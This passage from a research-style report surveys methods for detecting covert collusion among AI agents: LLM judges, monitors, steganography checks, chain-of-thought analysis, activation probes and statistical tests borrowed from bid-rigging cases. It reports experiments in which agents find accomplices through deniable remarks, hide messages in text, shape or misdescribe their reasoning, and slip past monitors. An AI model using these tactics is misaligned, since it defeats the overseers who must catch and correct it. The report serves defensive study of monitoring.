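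Mohsin and Rahman tested how well structure alone identifies colluders. They trained a simple classifier on message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluder scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent agent (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The classifier scored 0.88 when the innocent agents were ordinary committee members, but only 0.54 when they were agents that had received the same secret instruction and declined it. Structure therefore helped identify which agents had been given an extra instruction, but barely helped identify which of them followed it. An approved migration would probably produce a similar pattern, since it also gives a few agents an extra job.

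### Automated readers and their false alarms

Few companies can pay people to read everything their agents write, so a language model usually acts as the judge. Mohsin and Rahman gave two such judges the public discussions of committees with three to eight agents. The agents talked for four rounds and then voted between a fair option and a target option. In 1,000 discussions, one or more agents had secret instructions to steer the vote toward the target. Another 1,900 discussions had no collusion, but some included agents that looked suspicious for innocent reasons, such as coordinating honestly in private.

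The judges read each discussion before the vote. At a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent discussions, one judge caught 10% of the collusion attempts and the other caught 25%. An alarm was therefore useful evidence, being 10 to 25 times as likely for a colluding committee as for an innocent one, but each judge missed at least three-quarters of the attempts. Both judges were fairly small open models, and stronger ones might do better.

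Reading the agents' messages can improve detection only so much, because in 57% of the attempts no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Most of those attempts failed. In 81% of all successful attempts, a colluder had argued for the target in public. An investigator looking into harm that has already happened is therefore more likely to find something in the record than a monitor that has to catch every attempt.

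Hindsight can also mislead investigators. The judges' AUROC was 0.67 when they read the discussions before the vote and 0.97 when they read them after it. Successful collusion by definition includes votes for the target, so a judge could detect it from the result. Similarly, a judge that reads a transcript ending in a leak may report collusion because of the leak. The analyst should cut the transcript before the harmful step and mix it with transcripts from ordinary nights.

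Reading agents' messages works much better when the agents are open about what they are doing. Mohsin and Rahman also tested conversations published by Shi and colleagues (2026), in which agents started colluding without being instructed to and discussed it openly. On these conversations, a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.89.

### Finding a partner in public

In most experiments on collusion, researchers choose the partners in advance. In practice, an agent that wants an accomplice may first have to find one in a channel where honest colleagues and a monitor read every message. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad et al., 2026) tested whether agents could do this.

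In the experiment, three, five or seven agents discussed a payments project in a simulated company chat. Two were "schemers" with a hidden objective, and neither was told whether there was another schemer or who it was. The rest were told to do their work and report suspicious behaviour. Each agent posted one public message per round, for up to 15 rounds, and could keep private notes. Each schemer had one chance to privately name the agent it believed was its partner. The schemers succeeded if they named each other.

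The schemers in one condition received no advice about signalling, while those in the other were advised to use plausibly deniable remarks that fitted the work. Each percentage comes from 30 trials.

| Model and condition | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no guidance | 70% | 43% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, guidance | 93% | 57% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, guidance | 90% | 83% | 60% |
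| GPT-5.1, guidance | 43% | 13% | 3% |
| Both guess at random | 25% | 6% | 3% |

Without guidance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded. According to their private notes, Claude often held back because of the risk of detection, and GPT-5.1 mostly waited for its partner to act first. All three models now have successors, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the newest agents would do.

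In one successful trial, a schemer made a reasonable proposal about access to sensitive keys that involved two people. The other schemer built on the idea, and within a few rounds they were offering to draft the policy together. An honest colleague briefly found the offer suspicious but dropped the concern when the drafting stayed in the public channel. Three monitors that later read the whole conversation gave each schemer a suspicion score of at most 2 out of 10.

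Kaushik and colleagues tested nine monitors, using three models in three arrangements. The monitor either read each message in isolation, kept notes as it read, or read the full transcript at the end. Individual monitors caught between 17% and 45% of the 45 approaches that succeeded without guidance, where an approach counted as caught if the monitor flagged either schemer.

Kaushik and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of ordinary agents would be falsely flagged, so that figure doesn't measure how often monitors accuse honest agents in real work. A monitor that flagged 5% of agents at random would flag at least one member of about 10% of the pairs (1 − 0.95² = 0.0975). If we assume that innocent pairs would also be flagged about 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a flag is between about 2 and 5. With false alarms limited to 1%, the monitors caught at most 12% of individual schemers.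 The honest agents in the chat never flagged anyone.

Monitors did better when given a description of the signals that schemers had used in other conversations, along with a warning that ordinary engineers do the same things. They then caught 27 to 54% of the unguided approaches. Every conversation in the main test contained two schemers, so we don't know how often these monitors would flag a team without any.

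Understanding the messages better might not solve the problem. In a separate game, one agent could vaguely suggest to another that they take a third party's money together, while a guard read the message and could fine the sender. The guards recognised the suggestion as an attempt at collusion in 81 to 99% of their written explanations. When they did not impose the full fine, they said the sender could deny the attempt. The partners usually acted on the same message. A human analyst faces the same difficulty, because a remark may be clear enough for an accomplice to act on and still be too vague to support an accusation.

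### Messages hidden in ordinary text

A monitor can at least try to interpret a vague remark. With steganography, the sender hides a message inside text that appears to be about something else, and only a reader with the right method can recover it.

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani et al., 2024) described the danger of AI agents colluding through hidden messages. According to *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026), Motwani and colleagues found that leading models were quickly getting better at the skills involved, and saw early signs of simple hidden messages. Also in 2024, Mathew and colleagues saw simple schemes for hiding messages emerge when they trained models under pressure from an overseer.

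More recent models vary widely in how well they recover hidden messages. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked three smaller commercial models to hide short messages in 7,200 ordinary answers. They then gave all three models 158 answers with confirmed hidden messages, along with the rule the writer had received. Gemini-3.5-Flash recovered 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude-Haiku-4.5 one. Gemini had written most of these answers, which may have helped it. Even so, an analyst who relied on either of the other two models would have wrongly cleared nearly all of the texts.

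The search can also fail because the writer hides the message in an unexpected form. In 706 answers, Tailor and colleagues found the message in a form that the rule had not spelled out, using checks that they partly devised after looking at the answers. They rightly caution that a check that finds nothing doesn't prove that a text is clean. A match is much stronger evidence, since the added checks found none in 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages. The analyst should run these checks mechanically instead of trusting a model's reading. When Tailor and colleagues changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts, Gemini still reported the old message in 44.

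In theory, some hidden messages are impossible to detect from the text. If a scheme produces every possible text exactly as often as an honest writer would, the likelihood ratio is 1 for every text, and no reader, however capable, can do better than guessing. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* points out that such schemes exist but require the parties to share something beforehand. It also cites preliminary evidence that agents with tools may be able to build secure hidden channels from public descriptions.

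Imperfect schemes for hiding messages are hard to detect in practice because there is no standard for normal text. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that classical detection compares a suspect text with texts known to be innocent. Collecting innocent examples of a model's reasoning would require already knowing which ones contain hidden messages. Odd wording is not a reliable sign of a hidden message, because training can give a model odd habits of wording that mean nothing, and a text with a hidden message can read normally.

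Anwar and colleagues propose measuring how much the text improves the suspected recipient's performance. They compare this with the improvement for a trusted stand-in of similar ability that lacks the method for reading hidden messages. The steganographic gap is the recipient's improvement minus the stand-in's.

Suppose that A's status notes are the suspect text, and that the task is to pick one particular folder out of ten. Without the notes, C and the stand-in each pick it 10% of the time. With the notes, C picks it 90% of the time and the stand-in 15%. The gap is

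(90 − 10) − (15 − 10) = 75 percentage points.

The notes evidently contain something that C can use and the stand-in can't. This test can work even when the text looks completely normal, but the analyst has to guess which task the hidden information is for and be able to run C again. A gap between C and the stand-in can also have an innocent cause. If A and C have worked together for months, A may refer to "the usual place", which a newcomer wouldn't know. The stand-in should therefore have the same background documents and history as C.

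### Whether written reasoning shows purpose

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text seems to be the best evidence an analyst could have of a model's aims. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, the schemers' private notes, which the monitors could not see, often revealed the scheming. One schemer wrote that a colleague's suggestion "directly mirrors the structure of our hidden objective".

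Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which written reasoning can misrepresent what produced an action:

- The model has already settled on an answer and writes a justification for it afterwards. Researchers test for this by adding something that changes the answer, such as a hint, and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.
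- The model needs to write the text in order to reach its answer, but the words don't describe the computation. Researchers alter or remove parts of the text and see whether performance suffers as expected.
- The model hides its real reasoning in the wording. Researchers rephrase the text without changing its apparent meaning, and a drop in performance suggests that the exact words mattered.

No single test detects all three, so a model that passes one of them may still be misleading in another way.

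Suppose B wrote, "The backup failed, so I'll widen access." That fits an accident, but B might have written the same thing if a message from C had prompted it to widen access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly reports that, in tests with health questions, changes OpenAI made to the test shifted the model's answers, while the model's reasoning gave grounds that seemed unrelated to those changes. Compared with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra also wrote shorter reasoning, more often left it nearly empty, and in one set of coding tasks described a forbidden workaround as ordinary restructuring.

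A model may also be able to shape its reasoning on purpose. OpenAI tested this by giving models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments), GPT-6 Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. In one example, GPT-6 Astra followed an instruction to fill its reasoning with a description of a quiet room and still answered a history question correctly. The trend is less clear at other developers. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic found a slight increase in this ability for Claude Mythos 5.1, and that Google DeepMind found none for Gemini 4 Argon after accounting for length.

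OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-6 Astra could hide reasoning that a task required. Written reasoning should therefore be more informative about complicated plans than about simple steps. Working out how three agents could get a database past a company's controls probably takes some reasoning. Widening a folder's permissions takes almost none, so B's reasoning could easily omit the real purpose of the change. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the findings about evasion come largely from tests in which the model had instructions to evade monitoring, so they are better evidence of its abilities than of its usual behavior.

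Incriminating reasoning is usually stronger evidence than innocent reasoning, because an agent with no forbidden aim seldom writes that it has one. But it can still mislead, as when some of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning looked suspicious to OpenAI's monitor because the model had tried shortcuts and then undone them. An agent may also misdescribe what it is doing. After Cahyono told a DeepSeek agent that the reward had stopped, the agent wrote "still follow protocol" and then accepted work that the protocol required it to reject.

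The analyst should therefore read the reasoning alongside the actions. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, GPT-6 Astra could often evade monitors that were given only its reasoning. It almost never evaded a monitor that was given the whole record and had a low threshold for raising an alarm, though such a threshold also means more false alarms. Outside investigators may not be able to read the reasoning, since developers have commercial and safety reasons to withhold it in raw form.

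### What silence proves

Often the analyst reads all the messages and finds no hint of a plan or request to coordinate. This is stronger evidence against coordination when coordinating agents would have been more likely to leave something readable.

Suppose hidden channels were available, and coordinating agents would have left a recognisable message only 30% of the time. The probability of finding nothing is then 70% if the agents coordinated and nearly 100% if they reacted separately. The likelihood ratio is 0.7, so finding nothing hardly changes the odds of coordination. Now suppose the company had closed every hidden channel, so coordinating agents had to use ones the analyst can read, and the analyst would have recognised their messages 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.05, so finding nothing cuts the odds of coordination to a twentieth of what they were.

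Companies will rarely reach the second case. Before the incident, they would have to account for messages, shared folders, file names, permission changes, error logs and memory left over from earlier jobs. Agents that start fresh, with no shared memory, at least have less opportunity to agree on a code beforehand. But 95% is too high an estimate even for readable channels. The best monitor in *Who Else Is In?* caught 54% of the unguided approaches, and at that rate, finding nothing would only halve the odds of collusion.

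## Looking for coordination inside the models

Because agents can hide their messages, some researchers look for signs of collusion in the models' internal computations. So far, their methods are good at detecting whether an agent has instructions to collude, but much worse at detecting whether it has decided to follow them.

### Activations and probes

A language model passes each token of text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Qwen3-32B, a model anyone can download, has 64 layers, each of which produces 5,120 numbers per token. Patterns in these unlabeled numbers often correspond to something about the text or about what the model is doing.

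An activation probe is a simple classifier that learns to recognise one such pattern. Rose and colleagues trained theirs on simulated committees in which two of the four agents had secret instructions to collude. They recorded each agent's activations at the last token of its public messages and used logistic regression to find the weights that best separated colluders from honest members. Multiplying an agent's activations by these weights and adding up the results gives its score. With three numbers instead of 5,120, activations of 2, −1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0 would give

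2 × 0.8 + (−1) × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.0.

A high score means the agent's activations resemble those of the colluders in the training data. The resemblance could come from anything those colluders had in common, including the instruction itself.

### From agent scores to a group score

Some detectors judge each agent separately. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AcMAS, which is designed to find agents that an attacker has taken over. It averages the activations of agents known to be behaving normally and flags any agent whose activations are too far from that average. Collusion is harder to detect this way, because each colluder may look only slightly unusual, and a very unusual agent may be acting alone.

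Suppose four agents work together on three nights, and that honest agents score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.

| Night | A | B | C | D | Maximum | Average | Average of top two minus average of bottom two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| Tuesday | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Wednesday | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |

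Monday ranks as the most suspicious night by maximum score but the least suspicious by average. Agent A may have been deceiving the others by itself that night. On Wednesday, either all four agents were colluding or all four had read something that raised their scores, since deception probes also react to honest text about deception. Tuesday looks most like two agents working together against the rest, but it stands out only in the last column.

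Rose and colleagues call the maximum "Peak Suspicion" and the gap in the last column "Deception Split". They tested three other ways of combining the agents' data:

- The Asymmetry Probe feeds the variance, range, gap and average of the scores into a second small classifier.
- Sorted Concatenation lines up the agents' full activations from most to least suspicious and trains a classifier on the whole set.
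- Activation Alignment ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another, averaged over all pairs.

### Testing for an unknown group

These methods belong to a framework that Rose and colleagues call HELIOS (Hidden-state Ensemble Lens for Identification Of Scheming). It describes the agents, the channels between them, a sensor on each agent and a monitor that combines the readings. The monitor has to decide whether any group of two or more agents is colluding. It isn't told which group that might be, and four agents can form 11 such groups.

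One approach is to calculate, for every possible group, how much more probable the scores are if that group is colluding than if nobody is, and to take the largest result. Statisticians call this a generalised likelihood ratio. If two of the four agents are colluding, and the scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the most suspicious pair is simply the two highest scorers. The logarithm of the ratio is then

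gap² / (2σ²).

On Tuesday this is 1.5² / 2 = 1.125, which makes the ratio about 3.1. An analyst shouldn't update the odds of collusion with this ratio as they would with an ordinary likelihood ratio, because the calculation picks the best-fitting pair after seeing the scores. The result is therefore never below 1, even for an honest team. The alarm threshold has to come from runs known to be honest.

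If the number of colluders is unknown, the monitor can try each size in turn. For each size k, Mohsin and Rahman subtracted the average score of the other n − k agents from that of the k highest scorers, then divided by √(1/k + 1/(n − k)) because averages over few agents are noisier. On Monday, the result is 2.08 for A alone and 1.2 for the best pair, so the scan picks A alone. On Tuesday, it is 0.87 for the best single agent and 1.5 for A and C together, so the scan picks the pair.

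No test is known to be best in every case. The Neyman–Pearson lemma doesn't identify one here, because "some group is colluding" covers many different patterns of scores. Rose and colleagues describe two extremes. If agents collude rarely but with a strong signal each time, the monitor should use the highest score over the whole period. If they collude almost constantly with a faint signal, it should add up all the scores. An investigator seldom knows in advance which pattern to expect.

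### Accumulating evidence over time

A company that monitors agents as they work would like to stop them as soon as the evidence of collusion is strong enough, but repeated checks create more chances for a false alarm. If a test with a 5% false-alarm rate is run in ten independent rounds, it would flag an honest team at least once about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Sequential testing avoids this problem. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1 and multiplies it after each round by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable probability of ever flagging an honest team. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20.

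| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of new evidence | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Running total | 2 | 6 | 3 | 12 | 24 |

Here the alarm comes in round 5. The limit on false alarms holds because, for an honest team, the likelihood ratio in each round averages 1. The running total therefore behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets. At most 1 in 20 such gamblers can ever reach 20, because otherwise their average wealth would exceed the 1 they started with. This is Ville's inequality.

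Often the monitor can't calculate a likelihood ratio, but it can calculate a p-value, the probability that an honest team would produce a score at least as extreme. Rose and colleagues convert each p-value into a multiplier with the formula

(1 − p + p ln p) / (p (ln p)²).

A p-value of 0.01 gives a multiplier of 4.45. Two such rounds bring the total to 19.8, just below the threshold. Being able to stop at any time therefore makes the test somewhat slower. Rose and colleagues describe this method but leave large-scale tests to future work.

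The guarantee also depends on knowing how honest agents score. Mohsin and Rahman used a simpler live alarm, which went off too often when the agents' instructions had unfamiliar wording. After they set the threshold using a wording the probe had not seen in training, the false-alarm rate was 1.0% for a target of 1% and 5.6% for a target of 5%. Even when the guarantee holds, it limits the false-alarm rate for each run, so at α = 0.05 a company with 1,000 honest runs could expect up to 50 false alarms.

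### From committees to blackjack

Rose and colleagues tested their probes on NARCBench (Neural Activation Reading for Collusion Benchmark), which has three parts. The first contains 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents chooses between two options. In one, a hospital committee allocates a liver, and two members have secret instructions to favour the patient whom a major donor prefers. Each scenario also has an honest version. For training, they kept the 36 collusive runs in which both colluders visibly coordinated and voted as instructed.

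The second part tests whether the probe transfers to six other kinds of work, using 36 collusive runs and 36 honest ones. For example, a code reviewer ignores a security flaw that a colleague planted, or two analysts talk up a stock they secretly own. In the third part, four agents play 20 games of blackjack. Before each game, two of them invent a code made of casual remarks. One then tracks the cards and uses the code to tell its partner how much to bet. In one game, complaining about the weather means that the partner should sit out.

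The probe was trained only on the committees. The table gives its AUROC on the other parts for distinguishing collusive runs from honest ones, rather than colluders from innocent agents as before.

| Model | Other kinds of work, best method | Blackjack, best method | Blackjack, worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
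| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

On each model, the best method detected collusion in blackjack almost perfectly, but Rose and colleagues could tell which method was best only because they knew which runs were collusive. On GPT-OSS-20B, the best method was Activation Alignment, and Deception Split did worse than guessing. An investigator with a new model wouldn't know which of the two to trust.

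For the other kinds of work, the best method on Llama caught 38% of collusive runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That would be a likelihood ratio of 38, but 36 honest runs are too few to measure a 1% rate. Even with no false alarms in 36 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 8%, so the likelihood ratio could be as low as 5. Larger teams were also harder to judge. The best AUROC on Qwen fell from 0.88 to 0.64 when the two colluders were among eight agents instead of four, although blackjack runs remained easy to judge.

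Rose and colleagues also asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, to find the collusive blackjack games from the table talk alone.

| What the judge received | Collusive games flagged | Honest games flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A general request to look for anything suspicious | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| A description of card counting | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Examples from the committees | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
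| Examples of card counting | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The fairest comparison with the probes is the judge that saw committee examples, because the probes also learned from committees. That judge caught 11 of 20 games, and the probes did better. But the judge had a perfect result when it saw card-counting examples, so the table talk contained enough evidence. The probes' advantage was that they needed no examples of card counting.

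### Collusion that nobody instructed

All the colluders in NARCBench had instructions to collude. To test whether the probes also work without such instructions, Rose and colleagues ran a peer-review game like Cahyono's, in which agents often accept work they can't check properly. They counted 229 of 480 episodes as collusive. Sorted Concatenation reached an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64, while the other three methods scored about 0.5, no better than chance.

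A Claude judge read the agents' justifications and reflections and found that they stated their coordination in only 2 of the 229 episodes. Rose and colleagues don't know whether the agents colluded deliberately or just used poor judgement. If it was mostly poor judgement, the probes had little collusion to detect, and their low scores are less of a failure. Mohsin and Rahman's result is more worrying because their probe was also at chance (0.50) on Shi and colleagues' conversations, where the collusion was open.

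Experiments on deception by single agents also suggest training probes on uninstructed behaviour where possible. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) found that a probe trained on spontaneous deception was 98% accurate on instructed deception, while one trained on instructed deception was 89% accurate on spontaneous deception. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a wider gap, with a detector that was almost perfect on instructed deception but barely worked on spontaneous deception.

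### Agents that know about the monitor

Agents might behave differently if they know someone is examining their activations. Das and colleagues tested this in *You Can't Escape Your Own Activations* (2026) by warning colluders about the probe. According to Mohsin and Rahman's summary, the probe caught fewer colluders at a fixed threshold after the warning, but its AUROC hardly changed.

A colluder can avoid the alarm without any change in AUROC if the warning lowers every agent's score. Suppose a colluder scores 1.4, an honest agent scores 0.2 and the alarm threshold is 1. If the warning lowers both scores by 0.6, the colluder scores 0.8 and avoids the alarm, but it still ranks above the honest agent, which now scores −0.4. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it stays the same.

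Mohsin and Rahman saw this pattern in their test. Their monitor caught 87% of collusion attempts when agents had not been warned about it, 71% when they had, and 55% when colluders were also instructed to evade it. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss, so an analyst should set the threshold using honest agents that have received the same warning. Rose and colleagues found a similarly modest effect. Telling agents that they were being evaluated lowered the AUROC of Deception Split from 0.89 to 0.82. None of these experiments trained agents to defeat the probe, which could be a much harder test.

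### What the probe detects

A probe that separates colluders from honest agents might be detecting a shared purpose, a role given in the prompt or knowledge of wrongdoing. The three occur together in NARCBench's training data, because every colluder had a partner, a secret role and an instruction to conceal its motive.

Rose and colleagues took precautions against shortcuts, such as varying the wording and giving some honest agents aggressive personalities. They also checked that a probe couldn't separate two random halves of the honest agents. That check can't rule out that the main probe responds to the instruction to collude, because neither half had received it.

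Mohsin and Rahman could test this directly because some agents in their committees refused the instruction. They retrained a probe like Rose and colleagues' on those committees, and it could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). They also rebuilt AcMAS, whose code isn't public, and counted how many agents of each kind it flagged.

| Agents | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Colluders | 88% |
| Agents that refused the instruction | 85% |
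| Agents that coordinated honestly in private | 76% |
| Ordinary committee members | 19% |

A flag is 4.6 times as likely for a colluder as for an ordinary member, but only about 1.2 times as likely for a colluder as for an honest coordinator. A flag would therefore hardly help the analyst tell a joint plan from a planned migration, whose agents resemble the honest coordinators.

Better training helped less than it first appeared to. When Mohsin and Rahman included refusers among the innocent examples, the new probe separated them from colluders perfectly. But when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's input and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. Part of the fall may have come from the unfamiliar input, but a probe trained on agents that had freely chosen to join or refuse kept an AUROC of 0.73 after the same removal. This suggests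 activations contain some information about an agent's decision. But even with the instruction present, the best version of that probe caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and its worst false alarms were on honest coordinators.

The probes respond to more than the words of an instruction. Mohsin and Rahman also trained some agents to favour the wrong option, so the goal was in the model's weights and not in any prompt. Their probe separated these agents from agents with honest training almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995). They suggest that the probe mostly detects a collusive goal that the agent holds and has not refused, although the training could have left other traces.

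Some evidence also suggests that colluding models know they are doing wrong. In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) translated activations into words that a model was inclined to say. Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluders were inclined to say words related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse, compared with 33 of the same agents under honest instructions. For remorse alone, the numbers were 51 and 3. But the colluders had instructions to mislead the committee, so some of these words may just reflect what they had read.

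Molinari and Bettineschi also looked for concepts that two agents shared with each other but not with the other agents, which comes closer to measuring a shared purpose. The method worked well on committees (average AUROC 0.92) but hardly at all on NARCBench's other kinds of work (0.52), where honest agents with related roles also share concepts. Most company workflows, including the one with A, B and C, divide work into related roles.

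Several kinds of benign or partly benign team would help show what a probe detects.

| Control team | What the probe may be detecting if it flags this team |
|---|---|
| Agents that receive the instruction and refuse | The instruction |
| Honest agents with a private assignment and channel | A special role or private teamwork |
| A team in which one agent deceives the others without a partner | Deception, without any shared purpose |
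| Agents with approval for something normally forbidden | Signs of rule-breaking, even when the work is authorised |

Mohsin and Rahman's benchmark includes the first three but not the last, which matters most for telling a planned migration from collusion. Researchers could give two teams the same plan, roles and channel, and tell only one of them that a manager had approved the work. If the probe scored both teams the same, it would be detecting joint work rather than the agents' knowledge that the work was unauthorised.

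### Access to the activations

Developers can read the activations of their own models, and so can anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights, as Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* points out. A company that rents a model over the internet usually needs the provider's help to do this.

After an incident, an investigator with access to the agents' model can recompute its activations by feeding it the recorded text. The result is reliable only if the text includes the agents' full prompts, and an investigator who has those can read them for an instruction to collude. Probes are more useful when the instruction is hard to find or doesn't exist, for example because the agent acquired the goal in training. They probably wouldn't help with the employee who split a theft into three ordinary requests, because none of the three agents had a collusive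 goal to detect.

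## Testing whether similar behaviour has a common cause

An analyst who can't read a model's activations can usually still see when each agent acted. Two agents that repeatedly act on the same days may be influencing each other, or they may both be responding to something else. Economists who look for price-fixing have dealt with this problem for decades, and analysts can adapt several of their tests to AI agents.

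### How a shared trigger can look like coordination

Suppose agents A and B each change something in the staging area on 20% of days. If they act independently, both should make changes on 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of days, or 40 days in 1,000. In the log, both made changes on 146 of 1,000 days.

That is more than three times as often as expected, but the agents may still have had nothing to do with each other. Perhaps a test job fails on 20% of days, and both agents respond to failures. On a day with a failure, each agent acts with probability 0.85, whatever the other does. On any other day, it acts with probability 0.0375. Each agent then acts on 20% of days overall, because 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.0375 = 0.20. The probability that both act on the same day is

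0.2 × 0.85² + 0.8 × 0.0375² ≈ 0.146.

| Days | Number | A acts | B acts | Both act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test job fails | 200 | 170 | 170 | 144.5 |
| Test job succeeds | 800 | 30 | 30 | 1.1 |
| All days | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 145.6 |

The failed job is a common cause. Once the analyst knows whether it failed, knowing what A did does not help predict what B did, which statisticians call conditional independence. To account for the common cause, the analyst separates the days when the job failed from the days when it succeeded before comparing the agents. If A and B had both acted on 15 of the 800 days when the job succeeded, instead of about one, the failures could not explain the overlap.

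Sorting days by the trigger works only if the analyst has a record of when it occurred. If the log misses half of the failures, the analyst puts 100 days with a failure in the group without failures. Each agent acts on 115 of the 900 days in that group, so if they acted independently, both would act on about 15 of the same days. They actually both act on about 73, five times as many, even though the analyst controlled for the right trigger.

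A common cause isn't always innocent. An employee who splits a theft into three requests to separate agents is the common cause of the agents' behaviour, so a test that correctly finds no interaction between them doesn't clear the employee.

### Bids that should be independent

Competing builders also respond to the same outside factors, such as the price of oil, and an investigator has to allow for these before suspecting a cartel. In *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, Bajari and Ye (2003) modelled how firms should bid if they compete, assuming that the lowest bidder wins and that each firm knows its own costs but not its rivals'.

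One test is for conditional independence. After the economist accounts for the cost information all the firms could observe, what remains of a bid reflects only that firm's private information, so it should be unrelated to what remains of a rival's bid. Cartel members often fail this test because they submit phantom bids, which are meant to lose and only give the appearance of competition.

The other condition is symmetry, which Bajari and Ye call exchangeability. A firm's bid should depend on its rivals' costs and not on who the rivals are. If a nearby rival makes a firm bid lower, any other rival with the same costs should have the same effect. Cartel members tend to bid less aggressively against one another than against outsiders.

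Bajari and Ye tested both conditions on 138 auctions for seal coating, in which a contractor spreads oil and crushed rock on a road to make it last longer. The auctions took place in Minnesota and the Dakotas between 1994 and 1998. The independence test had three steps:

1. Predict each bid, as a fraction of the engineer's cost estimate, from the firm's distance to the site, how busy it was, its experience in that state, and the distance and spare capacity of its rivals.
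2. Subtract the prediction from the actual bid to get a residual.
3. For each pair of firms, calculate the correlation between their residuals across the auctions that both entered. Under competition, it should be about zero.

For symmetry, they checked whether two firms' bids responded in the same way to distances and capacities.

Four of the 23 pairs of firms that had met in at least four auctions failed the independence test. But three of those four pairs rarely met and worked in different parts of the market. The fourth pair, firms 2 and 4, had a correlation of −0.52 over 67 auctions. Firms 2 and 5 passed the independence test but failed the symmetry test (p = 0.004). Firm 2's owner had received a prison sentence for bid rigging in the 1980s, and firm 5's owner had paid a fine.

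Bajari and Ye could think of no hidden cost that would make one firm bid high whenever the other bid low, but phantom bidding would. Their method may account for part of the correlation, though. They gave every auction its own term in the prediction, which forces the residuals in each auction to add up to zero. With three independent and equally variable bidders, this alone produces a correlation of −0.5 between any two of them. The other pairs that met often, whose correlations were −0.15 and −0.19, are therefore a better baseline than zero. Firms 2 and 4 still stand out from those pairs, but by less than they do from zero.

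Next, Bajari and Ye compared three explanations: competition, a cartel of firms 2 and 4, and a cartel of firms 2 and 5. They asked two experts what profit margins were normal in the industry. Either cartel would have implied margins far above what the experts thought plausible, so Bajari and Ye calculated a probability close to 1 for competition. However, the experts ran leading firms in the industry and might have had reasons to understate normal margins.

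Unobserved costs can invalidate both tests. If two firms always use a quote from the same subcontractor and a third doesn't, the two firms' bids will move together for a reason missing from the data. The first version of Bajari and Ye's tests left out firms' experience in the state, and many pairs of firms failed. When Bajari and Ye described the pattern to contractors, the contractors immediately said familiarity with state rules mattered. After Bajari and Ye added experience in the state, most of the failures disappeared. An analyst who finds unexplained coordination between agents should likewise describe it to the engineers who run the system before accusing anyone.

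Colluding firms can pass the tests. If every firm in a market works out its competitive bid and submits 1.1 times that amount, the bids satisfy both conditions.

### Near ties

Measuring every relevant cost is often impossible. In *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion*, Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2022) avoided having to do so by looking only at auctions that one firm barely won.

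Cartels often take turns winning contracts, or let the previous winner keep a contract. Honest firms can produce the same patterns, because a firm with a lot of work has higher costs and wins less often, which looks like taking turns, and the firm that already holds a contract may be able to do the work more cheaply. But costs shouldn't determine who wins when bids are nearly tied.

If each firm's chance of winning an auction changes smoothly with its bid, narrow winners and narrow losers should look alike on average. Suppose a firm has a 40% chance of winning if it bids 100, 42% if it bids 99, and 38% if it bids 101. When it bids 100, there is a 2% chance that the lowest rival bid falls between 100 and 101, so that the firm narrowly wins, and a 2% chance that it falls between 99 and 100, so that the firm narrowly loses. Given a near tie, the firm therefore wins half the time, whether it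 is a cheap firm or an expensive one. But if a cartel has decided that the incumbent will win and the others bid just above it, narrow winners will mostly be incumbents.

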